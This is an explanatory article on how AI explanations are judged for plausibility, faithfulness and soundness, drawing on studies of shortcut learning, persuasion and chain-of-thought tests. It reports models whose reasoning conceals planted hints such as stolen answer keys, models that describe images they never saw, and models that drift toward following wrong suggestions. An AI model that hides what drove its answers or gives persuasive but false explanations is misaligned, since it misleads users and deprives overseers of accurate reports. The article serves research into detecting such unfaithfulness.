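# Plausibility, faithfulness and justificatory soundness as separate properties of AI explanations

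## What an AI explanation is and three questions to ask of it

In AI research, an explanation is anything a person receives as the answer to why a system produced a particular output. It may be a few highlighted words in a document, a paragraph of prose or a page of worked reasoning. The recipient is the person who reads the explanation and then judges or decides something, though in some experiments a second model takes that person's place. The field that builds and tests explanations is called explainable AI (XAI).

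The field of AI explanation exists because nobody wrote down the rules that a modern AI system follows. Training sets the system's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network with 6,963,081 parameters to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Large language models have hundreds of billions. A doctor who wants to know why the pneumonia network flagged a patient would learn nothing from reading its parameters.

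### Forms of explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three forms of explanation: highlights, free text and chains of thought. A highlight marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered. For a text, the method scores the importance of every token (a word or piece of a word). It can do this by deleting the token and measuring how much the output changes, or by fitting a simple, readable model that imitates the complicated one on inputs close to this one. For an image, the result is a heat map laid over the picture.

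Sun's running example is a fact-checking model that compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a piece of evidence. An explanation might highlight the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA", leaving the recipient to work out how they are connected. A more elaborate highlight links pairs of phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". A free-text explanation describes the connection in sentences and can include facts that are not in the input.

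A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers, and people also came to use it as an explanation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person with a whiteboard and a memory that resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Only the writing on the board carries over, so it matters a great deal to the final answer. But it may be a poor record of how the person got there, because they may do several sums in their head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker misreads.

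Explanations also differ in when they appear. In what Sun calls a predict-then-explain system, the model draws an answer *y* from the input *x*, and then draws an explanation *z* from *x* and *y* together. An explain-then-predict system draws *z* from *x* first, and then *y* from *x* and *z*. Other systems learn to produce both within a shared model. Highlights usually come afterwards, from a separate method applied to a finished prediction. Text that precedes the answer may have helped to produce it, which text that follows the answer cannot have done, but the model may equally have reached the answer another way.

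The label "post-hoc" can mislead here. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) uses it only when one model predicts and a different one explains, and uses "ante-hoc" when the same model does both, as when the weights of a linear regression serve as its explanation. A chatbot that answers and then justifies its answer explains after the event, but the same model produces both the answer and the justification.

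### Training by reward

Free text and chains of thought come from language models, which first learn to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then often train them with reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward function scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a program that checks a sum, from a person's rating or from another model.

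A penalty usually holds the model near its starting point. In Clay and colleagues' notation, training maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*)/*c* − *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

where *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, *c* is a constant, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model it started as.

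The loop can only reinforce what the model writes. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation and gave no credit for near misses. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned. Giving partial credit can avoid this problem. An all-or-nothing reward presumably will not teach a model to describe its own computation in its explanations if it almost never does so to begin with.

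Reward training also changes traits that play no part in the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that for any trait one can read off a prompt and its response, the change in the trait's average level over one training step is

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

where *s* is the amount of the trait in a response and ω is the factor by which the step multiplied that response's probability. If the responses that gain probability tend to have the trait, the trait spreads, whatever earned them the reward. Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion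 in the test. An explanation has many traits at once, so a reward for one of them may well raise or lower others.

### One X-ray, three explanations

In this invented example, a hospital system reads a patient's chest X-ray and outputs "pneumonia". The image shows a clouded area in the lower right lung, which is good evidence of pneumonia, but the system did not use it. It relied on a ward code in the margin of the image, because that ward had many pneumonia patients in the training data. In real life, nobody would know this without careful testing.

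Now suppose that a doctor asks why the system gave this output, and consider three possible replies:

- There is clouding in the lower right lung.
- The margin carries the code of a ward with many pneumonia patients.
- Dark, branching airways stand out against whitened tissue in the upper left lung, a pattern typical of pneumonia. (The image contains no such pattern.)

Three questions apply to each reply.

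| Explanation | Does it convince? | Does it describe the computation? | Does it support the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouded lower right lung | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ward code | Hardly, as a reason to treat the patient | Yes | Barely |
| Branching airways | Many readers, until someone checks the image | No | No |

The ward code has parallels in real networks. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai Hospital's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the emergency images carried distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed a network using such marks. Their heat maps often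 highlighted the left/right markers, well outside the lungs. When they swapped these markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed accordingly.

Zech and colleagues' figures also show why the ward code's entry in the table's last column is "barely" and not "no". Learning that an X-ray comes from a ward and not from the emergency department raises the probability of pneumonia by about eight percentage points. That is some evidence, but it is the same for every patient on the ward and has nothing to do with this patient's lungs. Its strength also depends on which patients are included. Across two hospital systems with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, a rule that used only the image's source scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A network trained on images from both systems scored 0.931 on new images from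 them and 0.815 on images from a third.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images that were missing from the prompt. On average, the models confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on a held-out test, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A model can therefore give a right answer and a fluent description of an image it has never seen.

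Whether an explanation convinces depends on the reader and on what the reader wants to know. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. An engineer might believe that the system relied on the ward code, but a doctor would still not accept the code as a reason to prescribe antibiotics. Similarly, the statement that the lung is clouded is true of the patient, but it suggests something false about the system when given as the reason the system said "pneumonia".

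Each question concerns a different property of the explanation. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the model's output. Both definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Justificatory soundness is whether the content of the explanation is true and supports the conclusion, regardless of who offers it or how the system reached that conclusion.

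The idea behind justificatory soundness is not new. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies findings from the social sciences to AI, distinguishes justification from explanation. A justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour a belief or act, and motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone believed or acted.

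### Two names for three properties

Much of the literature on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, names only two of the three properties, plausibility and faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe these as the two key dimensions on which researchers commonly evaluate explanations, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same pair. Sun adds utility, but that concerns whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, not whether it is true and supports the conclusion. Because justificatory soundness has no name of its own, it tends to be treated as part of plausibility or faithfulness.

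Some accounts of plausibility include validity. Levy and colleagues call a model's reasoning text plausible because it convinces readers and presents a valid path to the solution. The branching airways example would convince many readers without presenting a valid path. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats plausibility as the appearance of coherence, whether or not the reasoning is valid.

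It can also end up in the definition of faithfulness. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on chains of arithmetic such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where the numbers wrap around at 97. One of their two definitions counts the reasoning as faithful if the middle step and the result are both correct. They acknowledge that this cannot distinguish a model that works through the step from one that supplies it as an after-the-fact explanation, so their other definition tests whether the result changes when someone alters the step. In the X-ray example, the correctness test would misjudge two of the three explanations. It would pass the clouded lung, because a competent radiologist would cite it, and fail the ward code, which is the only explanation that describes the computation.

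*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) mixes the properties to a lesser degree. It separates faithfulness from accuracy, but it requires that the reasoning and the answer form a coherent whole and that altering the reasoning can change the output. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs from twelve models were unfaithful, mostly because they lacked coherence. Coherence is a virtue in an argument, but it is less clear that a faithful description must have it, because an accurate description of a muddled computation would also be muddled.

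Several works on explainability use "soundness" differently, to mean accuracy about the model. In *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025), explaining is sound if the model behaves as the explanations state. Sokol and Flach use the word for truthfulness to the predictive model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses it for whether a heat map shows the true causes of a prediction. All of these uses fall under faithfulness as defined above. In that sense the ward code is the sound explanation and the clouded lung is unsound, which is the reverse of how they rate on justificatory soundness.

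## Plausibility, or whether an explanation convinces people

Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines it as coherence with human reasoning and understanding, a definition that leaves open whose reasoning counts.

### Three measures

Researchers measure at least three things under the name of plausibility. Some score how much an explanation overlaps with one a person produced for the same case. Others ask people to rate how good, clear or satisfying the explanation is. A few record how much reading it changes people's beliefs.

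These measures can give different results for the X-ray example. Suppose a radiologist has outlined the clouded area in the lower right lung. The explanation that cites the clouding matches the outline, and the radiologist would probably rate it highly. But it may not change their mind, because they had already seen the clouding and diagnosed pneumonia. The explanation that cites invented branching airways in the other lung has no overlap with the outline, but a reader without the image might rate it highly and become more confident of pneumonia. The explanation that cites the ward code also has no overlap, and a doctor would rate it poorly as a reason for treatment, but it might change the doctor's belief the most by giving them a reason to disregard the system.

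Overlap is the easiest of these to measure, because once people have marked the important words or regions, a program can score any number of explanations against them. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion. For text, a standard source of human highlights was ERASER, a benchmark released by DeYoung and colleagues in 2020 that combined seven datasets: Evidence Inference (clinical trial reports), BoolQ (yes/no questions), Movie Reviews, FEVER (fact-checking), MultiRC (reading comprehension), CoS-E (common-sense questions) and e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

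The usual scores are precision, the share of the model's highlighted words that the person also highlighted, and recall, the share of the person's words that the model also highlighted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would change its answer if the film were about Hawaii. Suppose a person asked to justify a negative rating highlights "disappointed", "so" and "short", while the model's explanation highlights "Iran" and "disappointed". The two selections share one word, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. Leaving "Iran" out of the explanation raises precision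 to 1 and F1 to 0.5, even though that word decided the outcome.

Ratings involve a reader, but they also reflect features that have little to do with an explanation's merit. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people tended to give higher ratings to longer explanations of recommendations (a rank correlation of 0.46) and to ones that were harder to read (0.31). Length may be a sign of detail, but difficulty does little to make an explanation better.

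### Evidence that explanations change beliefs

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured belief more directly. They took 100 questions from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and paired each question with its correct answer and a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers. For example, one question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. The argument for this answer is that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the argument against it is that many people share theirs.

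Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, another five after reading the argument against it, and five more after reading both. Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 earlier ratings of the same answers, made without any argument.

Opposing arguments had the largest effect. They lowered the average rating of correct answers by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the general ones, although they described only what might be true of the case. They also lowered the ratings of wrong answers, by 0.49 and 0.45. Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45, but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes readers suspect that it is not so obvious.

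The evidence that supporting arguments shift people's ratings is weaker than the evidence for opposing arguments. On the social questions, the overall shift from supporting arguments was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), and a pull from both ends of the scale towards the middle could partly reflect cautious rating. Different people also gave the ratings with and without arguments, so the experiment shows a difference between groups but did not track whether individuals changed their minds.

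The length of an argument had almost no relation to how far it moved the ratings. In the recommendation study, by contrast, people rated longer explanations more highly. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but people may admire long explanations without believing them any more than short ones.

Palta and colleagues also ran the experiment on 17 language models. Unlike people, the models gave correct answers higher ratings after reading an argument for them, by 0.25 to 0.42 points on average. Researchers who use a model in place of a human recipient may therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

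### Ratings and performance

An explanation may change people's beliefs for the worse, and their own ratings are a poor guide to whether it has. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer. The explanation listed the main ingredients for half of the questions and showed four similar meals for the other half.

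Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 65% said they trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals. When the AI was right, the difference in accuracy was not significant. Preferences depended on the task. Among another 183 people, who had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, 62% preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

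Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a similar pattern among 199 people who had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. The more people trusted the AI and wanted to keep using it, the worse they did when it was wrong. In those cases, participants who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to wait, ask for them or make their own choice first. People without any AI found it 49% of the time. Yet the two groups with AI gave similar average trust ratings, 3.91 and 3.72 out of 5.

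Newer studies use explanations from language models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates hard mathematics and science problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

| What people saw | Rated it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
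|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

People rated the one-sided argument for the answer highest, and it led them to accept the most wrong answers. They rated the full chain of thought lowest, although it tied for the highest accuracy. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing, but their figures are more favorable to these explanations than that. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who read the one-sided argument accepted 14 percentage points more of the right answers and only 4 points more of the wrong ones. With groups this small, the 4-point difference could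 easily be due to chance.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in which 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further.

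Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations from a language model were rated highest for clarity and perceived understanding, and people who saw them also did best, with 72.5% correct. Those who saw only the model's prediction got 48.5%, and the model alone got 60%. The high ratings may have been deserved because LSAT questions contain the information needed to answer them, so readers could check the explanations. Overall, a high rating seems to be weak evidence about performance, but it isn't a bad sign. Accordingly, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat perceived quality and effect on decisions as separate targets in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*.

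People can also overestimate how well they understand the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers. Explanations raised their confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### The case against plausibility as a target

Jin and colleagues argue that nobody should choose or train explanation methods for plausibility as an end in itself. They examine the usual reasons for doing so one at a time, assuming for the sake of argument that the explanations are already reasonably faithful.

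| Reason for seeking plausibility | Objection |
|---|---|
| Plausible explanations are easier to understand. | Implausible ones can be clear too. A heat map over a flower is a baffling explanation of the output "bee". A caption that names the flower makes it clear what the system used, although a flower is still a bad reason to say "bee". |
| They make the system more transparent. | To score plausibility, one compares the explanation with human opinion. The comparison does not involve the model's workings. |
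| They make the system more trustworthy. | They increase trust in individual answers, including wrong ones. Users who discover this may lose trust in the whole system. |
| People judge each other's explanations this way. | People and models decide differently, so a human explanation is the wrong standard for what a model did. |
| They show that the model has learned the right features. | This can be true when developers retrain the model. If they only change the explanation method, the model has learned nothing. |
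| They are a sign that the prediction is right. | Developers do not build explanation methods in a way that guarantees this. |

The main danger is plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which Jin and colleagues call misleading explanations. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, a person who uses plausibility to decide when to accept the AI's answer cannot be more accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

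A small calculation shows why. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *H* the doctor's. The doctor accepts a share *t* of the AI's right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, and otherwise decides alone, with the same accuracy on every case. Together they are right in this share of cases:

*A*[*t* + (1 − *t*)*H*] + (1 − *A*)(1 − *f*)*H*

If the doctor accepts right and wrong answers equally often, *t* and *f* both equal *p*, and the formula reduces to *pA* + (1 − *p*)*H*. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one. Suppose instead that the doctor accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70%, their combined accuracy is 87.2%. If more plausible explanations raise the acceptance rates to 100% and 90%, combined accuracy falls to 81.4%, because it gains 1.2 percentage points from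 the cases the AI gets right and loses 7 from those it gets wrong.

The argument depends on two empirical claims. The first is that plausibility makes people accept answers. Jin and colleagues' evidence comes from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from scans, then saw the AI's grade with a heat map and made a final decision. The surgeons also scored, from 0 to 10, how closely the heat map matched their clinical judgement. The average score was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. The difference remained after adjusting for how easy each scan was, but a surgeon who already agreed with the AI would probably see a closer match anyway.

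The evidence is mixed on the other claim, that plausibility does not track correctness. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. But on another of their measures, for brain tumours, plausibility correlated with the quality of the prediction at about 0.3 to 0.4. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read a one-sided argument accepted right answers 16 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 6 points for people who saw only the answer. In cases like the last two, the theorem's condition does not hold, and a plausible explanation can help.

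Jacovi and Goldberg object to the pursuit of plausibility on ethical grounds. They see plausibility as something the explainer wants, because people often give explanations to justify themselves or to persuade. The recipient of an AI explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. When the model is wrong, they argue, a persuasive explanation turns an honest mistake into something closer to a lie. In the film review example, a developer who trains the model to match human highlights rewards it for concealing its reliance on "Iran". The comparison with lying is less apt if the model does not intend to deceive, but the developer still chose to train it to match those highlights.

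A good reply to both objections is that an explanation nobody can follow or believe is useless. If the hospital's engineers refused to believe that the system had read a ward code, they would not fix the system. An explanation therefore needs some minimum plausibility to be useful, but this gives no reason to make it as plausible as possible.

Jin and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They would keep plausibility as a means, and favour methods whose explanations are more plausible when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. An implausible explanation then serves as a warning. Something like this happened in Palod and colleagues' experiment. When people found a chain of thought unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers. Their judgements were correct 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful.

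### Why language models produce plausible explanations

Agarwal and colleagues give two main reasons why language models are good at plausible explanations. First, the models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up the forms people use to give reasons. Second, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards models for responses people prefer. Neither kind of training requires the explanation to describe the model's computation. Palod and colleagues also suspect that RLHF makes explanations satisfying to read, though their experiment did not test this.

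Fluent narratives can also make other kinds of explanation more convincing. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which language models turned the output of standard explanation methods into short narratives. One of these methods scores how much each input feature contributed, and general readers found the narrative more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases.

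In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the answers and chains of thought came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards. When participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they preferred V3's arguments, although R1 had produced the answers.

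## Faithfulness, or whether an explanation tracks the model's computation

Palod and colleagues' participants had no way to tell from V3's arguments that another model had produced the answers. A reader can tell whether an explanation is clear and persuasive, but finding out whether it is faithful requires testing the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by reference to the model's "reasoning process". This definition is hard to apply because a network's computation consists of millions or billions of additions and multiplications, and researchers have no agreed way to decide when two such computations count as the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use in 2020 and found many inconsistent definitions, all of which relied on one or more of three assumptions.

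### What the tests assume

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed in 2019 how to construct such cases by training a model to copy another's predictions while yielding different explanations. The assumption also applies to explanations that are themselves small models, such as a decision tree that imitates a network. The tree is unfaithful in any case where its prediction differs from the network's. When an explanation cannot make predictions, a person can try to predict the model's output from it, which tests simulatability.

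Taken literally, the model assumption is false. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time and one that uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 always give the same answer, but they compute it differently. Similarly, a network that uses ward codes and one that uses the appearance of the lungs would make the same prediction for every patient in a hospital where clouded lungs occurred only on one ward. It would be correct to explain these two networks differently.

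The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, it counts against a method if its explanations change a lot when the input and output hardly change. Kindermans and colleagues (2019) shifted every input by a constant amount and checked whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. Such tests are harder with text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The assumption can also fail. A network might use the ward code when it is legible and the lungs when it is not, so a small smudge would change its reasoning but not its diagnosis.

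The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Explanations that highlight important words need something like this assumption because they cannot show how the words work together. In "not bad", for example, each word's effect on whether a review is positive depends on the other word. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on the linearity assumption, but do not endorse it themselves.

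All three are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would have to cover a vast number of inputs.

### Rules for testing, and degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to score others against.

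They also exclude gold labels, the answers that people have marked as correct. A wrong output needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does, and scoring against correct answers favours explanations of what the model should have done. Better decisions by people who see an explanation don't count as evidence of faithfulness either, because an explanation could improve decisions merely by looking better when the model is right.

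The same rules apply to models that their developers call interpretable by design. Many researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word, as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge would act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

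Yet Jacovi and Goldberg also think the field's standard for faithfulness is too strict. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample to any method will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. Sun (2026) similarly describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's workings.

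### Removing parts of the input

For highlights, the usual way to measure the degree of faithfulness is erasure: delete the highlighted words and see what happens to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg credit Yu and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues (both 2019) with turning this into two scores. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer *y*, *x* is the input and *h* is the highlighted part, then

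comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *h*)

sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *h* alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those words. It should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone are nearly enough. (The name is confusing, since a lower score means a more sufficient highlight.)

For the review of the film about Iran, the model might give "negative" a probability of 0.90. This number and the others here are invented.

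| Highlight | *p* without it | Comprehensiveness | *p* with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Iran" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "disappointed", "so", "short" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

"Iran" does better on both scores, although a human annotator would have chosen the other words. Highlighting the whole review would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so comparisons are fair only between highlights of similar length.

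Erasure gives misleading results when the model can reach its answer in more than one way. Suppose the review also mentioned Tehran, and either name was enough to trigger "negative". Deleting "Iran" would then barely change the prediction, so the word's comprehensiveness would be near zero even though the model used it. A review with words missing is also unlike the model's training data, so the probability may fall because the text is unusual rather than because those particular words are gone.

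*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to images and written explanations, and partly guards against the second problem. An image-editing model removed one small object from each photograph and filled in the background. After filtering, 5,307 pairs of images remained. Eight models answered a question about both images in each pair and explained their answers, and another model checked whether either explanation mentioned the object. As a control, the same editor reproduced images without removing anything. This shifted the answers less than removing an object did.

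The size of the shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. If three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. In a faithful set of explanations, objects that cause large shifts should come up more often than objects that cause small ones. This did not hold reliably for the models' explanations. Some left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and others included one whose removal hardly changed them.

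Explanations written after the answer tracked the shifts better than chains of thought written before it, even though only the chain of thought can influence the answer.

The study also shows how a badly chosen score can hide unfaithful explanations. An older score counts an explanation as a failure only if removing an object changes the model's top answer and the explanation does not mention that object. Suppose the answer changes in 50 of 1,000 cases and the explanations omit the object in 40 of those 50. The score is still 96%, though the explanations mentioned only 10 of the 50 objects whose removal changed the answer.

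### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add a cue that will probably sway the model, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others gave it as the answer in the question's metadata, in an automated grader's key or in a stolen answer key. The sixth only moved the option to position A.

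Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. The five hints given in words produced 10,276 such cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate was only weakly related to the number of parameters.

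| Hint | Influenced cases | Chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader's key | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Some switches may not be due to the hint, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer. Moving the option to position A led to only 186 switches in 5,976 runs, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. That is too few to matter for the "stolen key" hint, but if 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier answer" hint were unrelated to the hint, and the chains of thought were right not to mention it, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% rather than 35.5%.

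The results depend even more on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Young also tried a classifier that looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. It put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3%, compared with Sonnet's 53.9%. A keyword search would count a chain of thought that mentions the professor and then gives some other reason for the same answer, but Sonnet might not. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, but hint tests still require some judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement.

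Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for that model in 2025, and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference partly to newer, more explicit hints and partly to a broader standard for acknowledgement. A rate like this therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short.

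If an explanation omits a planted hint, that is good evidence that it left out a cause of the answer. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the rest of the explanation may still be wrong. Hint tests also cover only the influences that a researcher thought to plant.

### Editing the chain of thought

Researchers can test a chain of thought more directly by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and added mistakes to them. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks.

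For their benchmark, RFEval, Han and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write subtly flawed reasoning that led to a specific wrong answer for each of 7,186 problems. They inserted this at the start of the tested model's own reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They scored only the cases in which the inserted reasoning contradicted the model's original conclusion.

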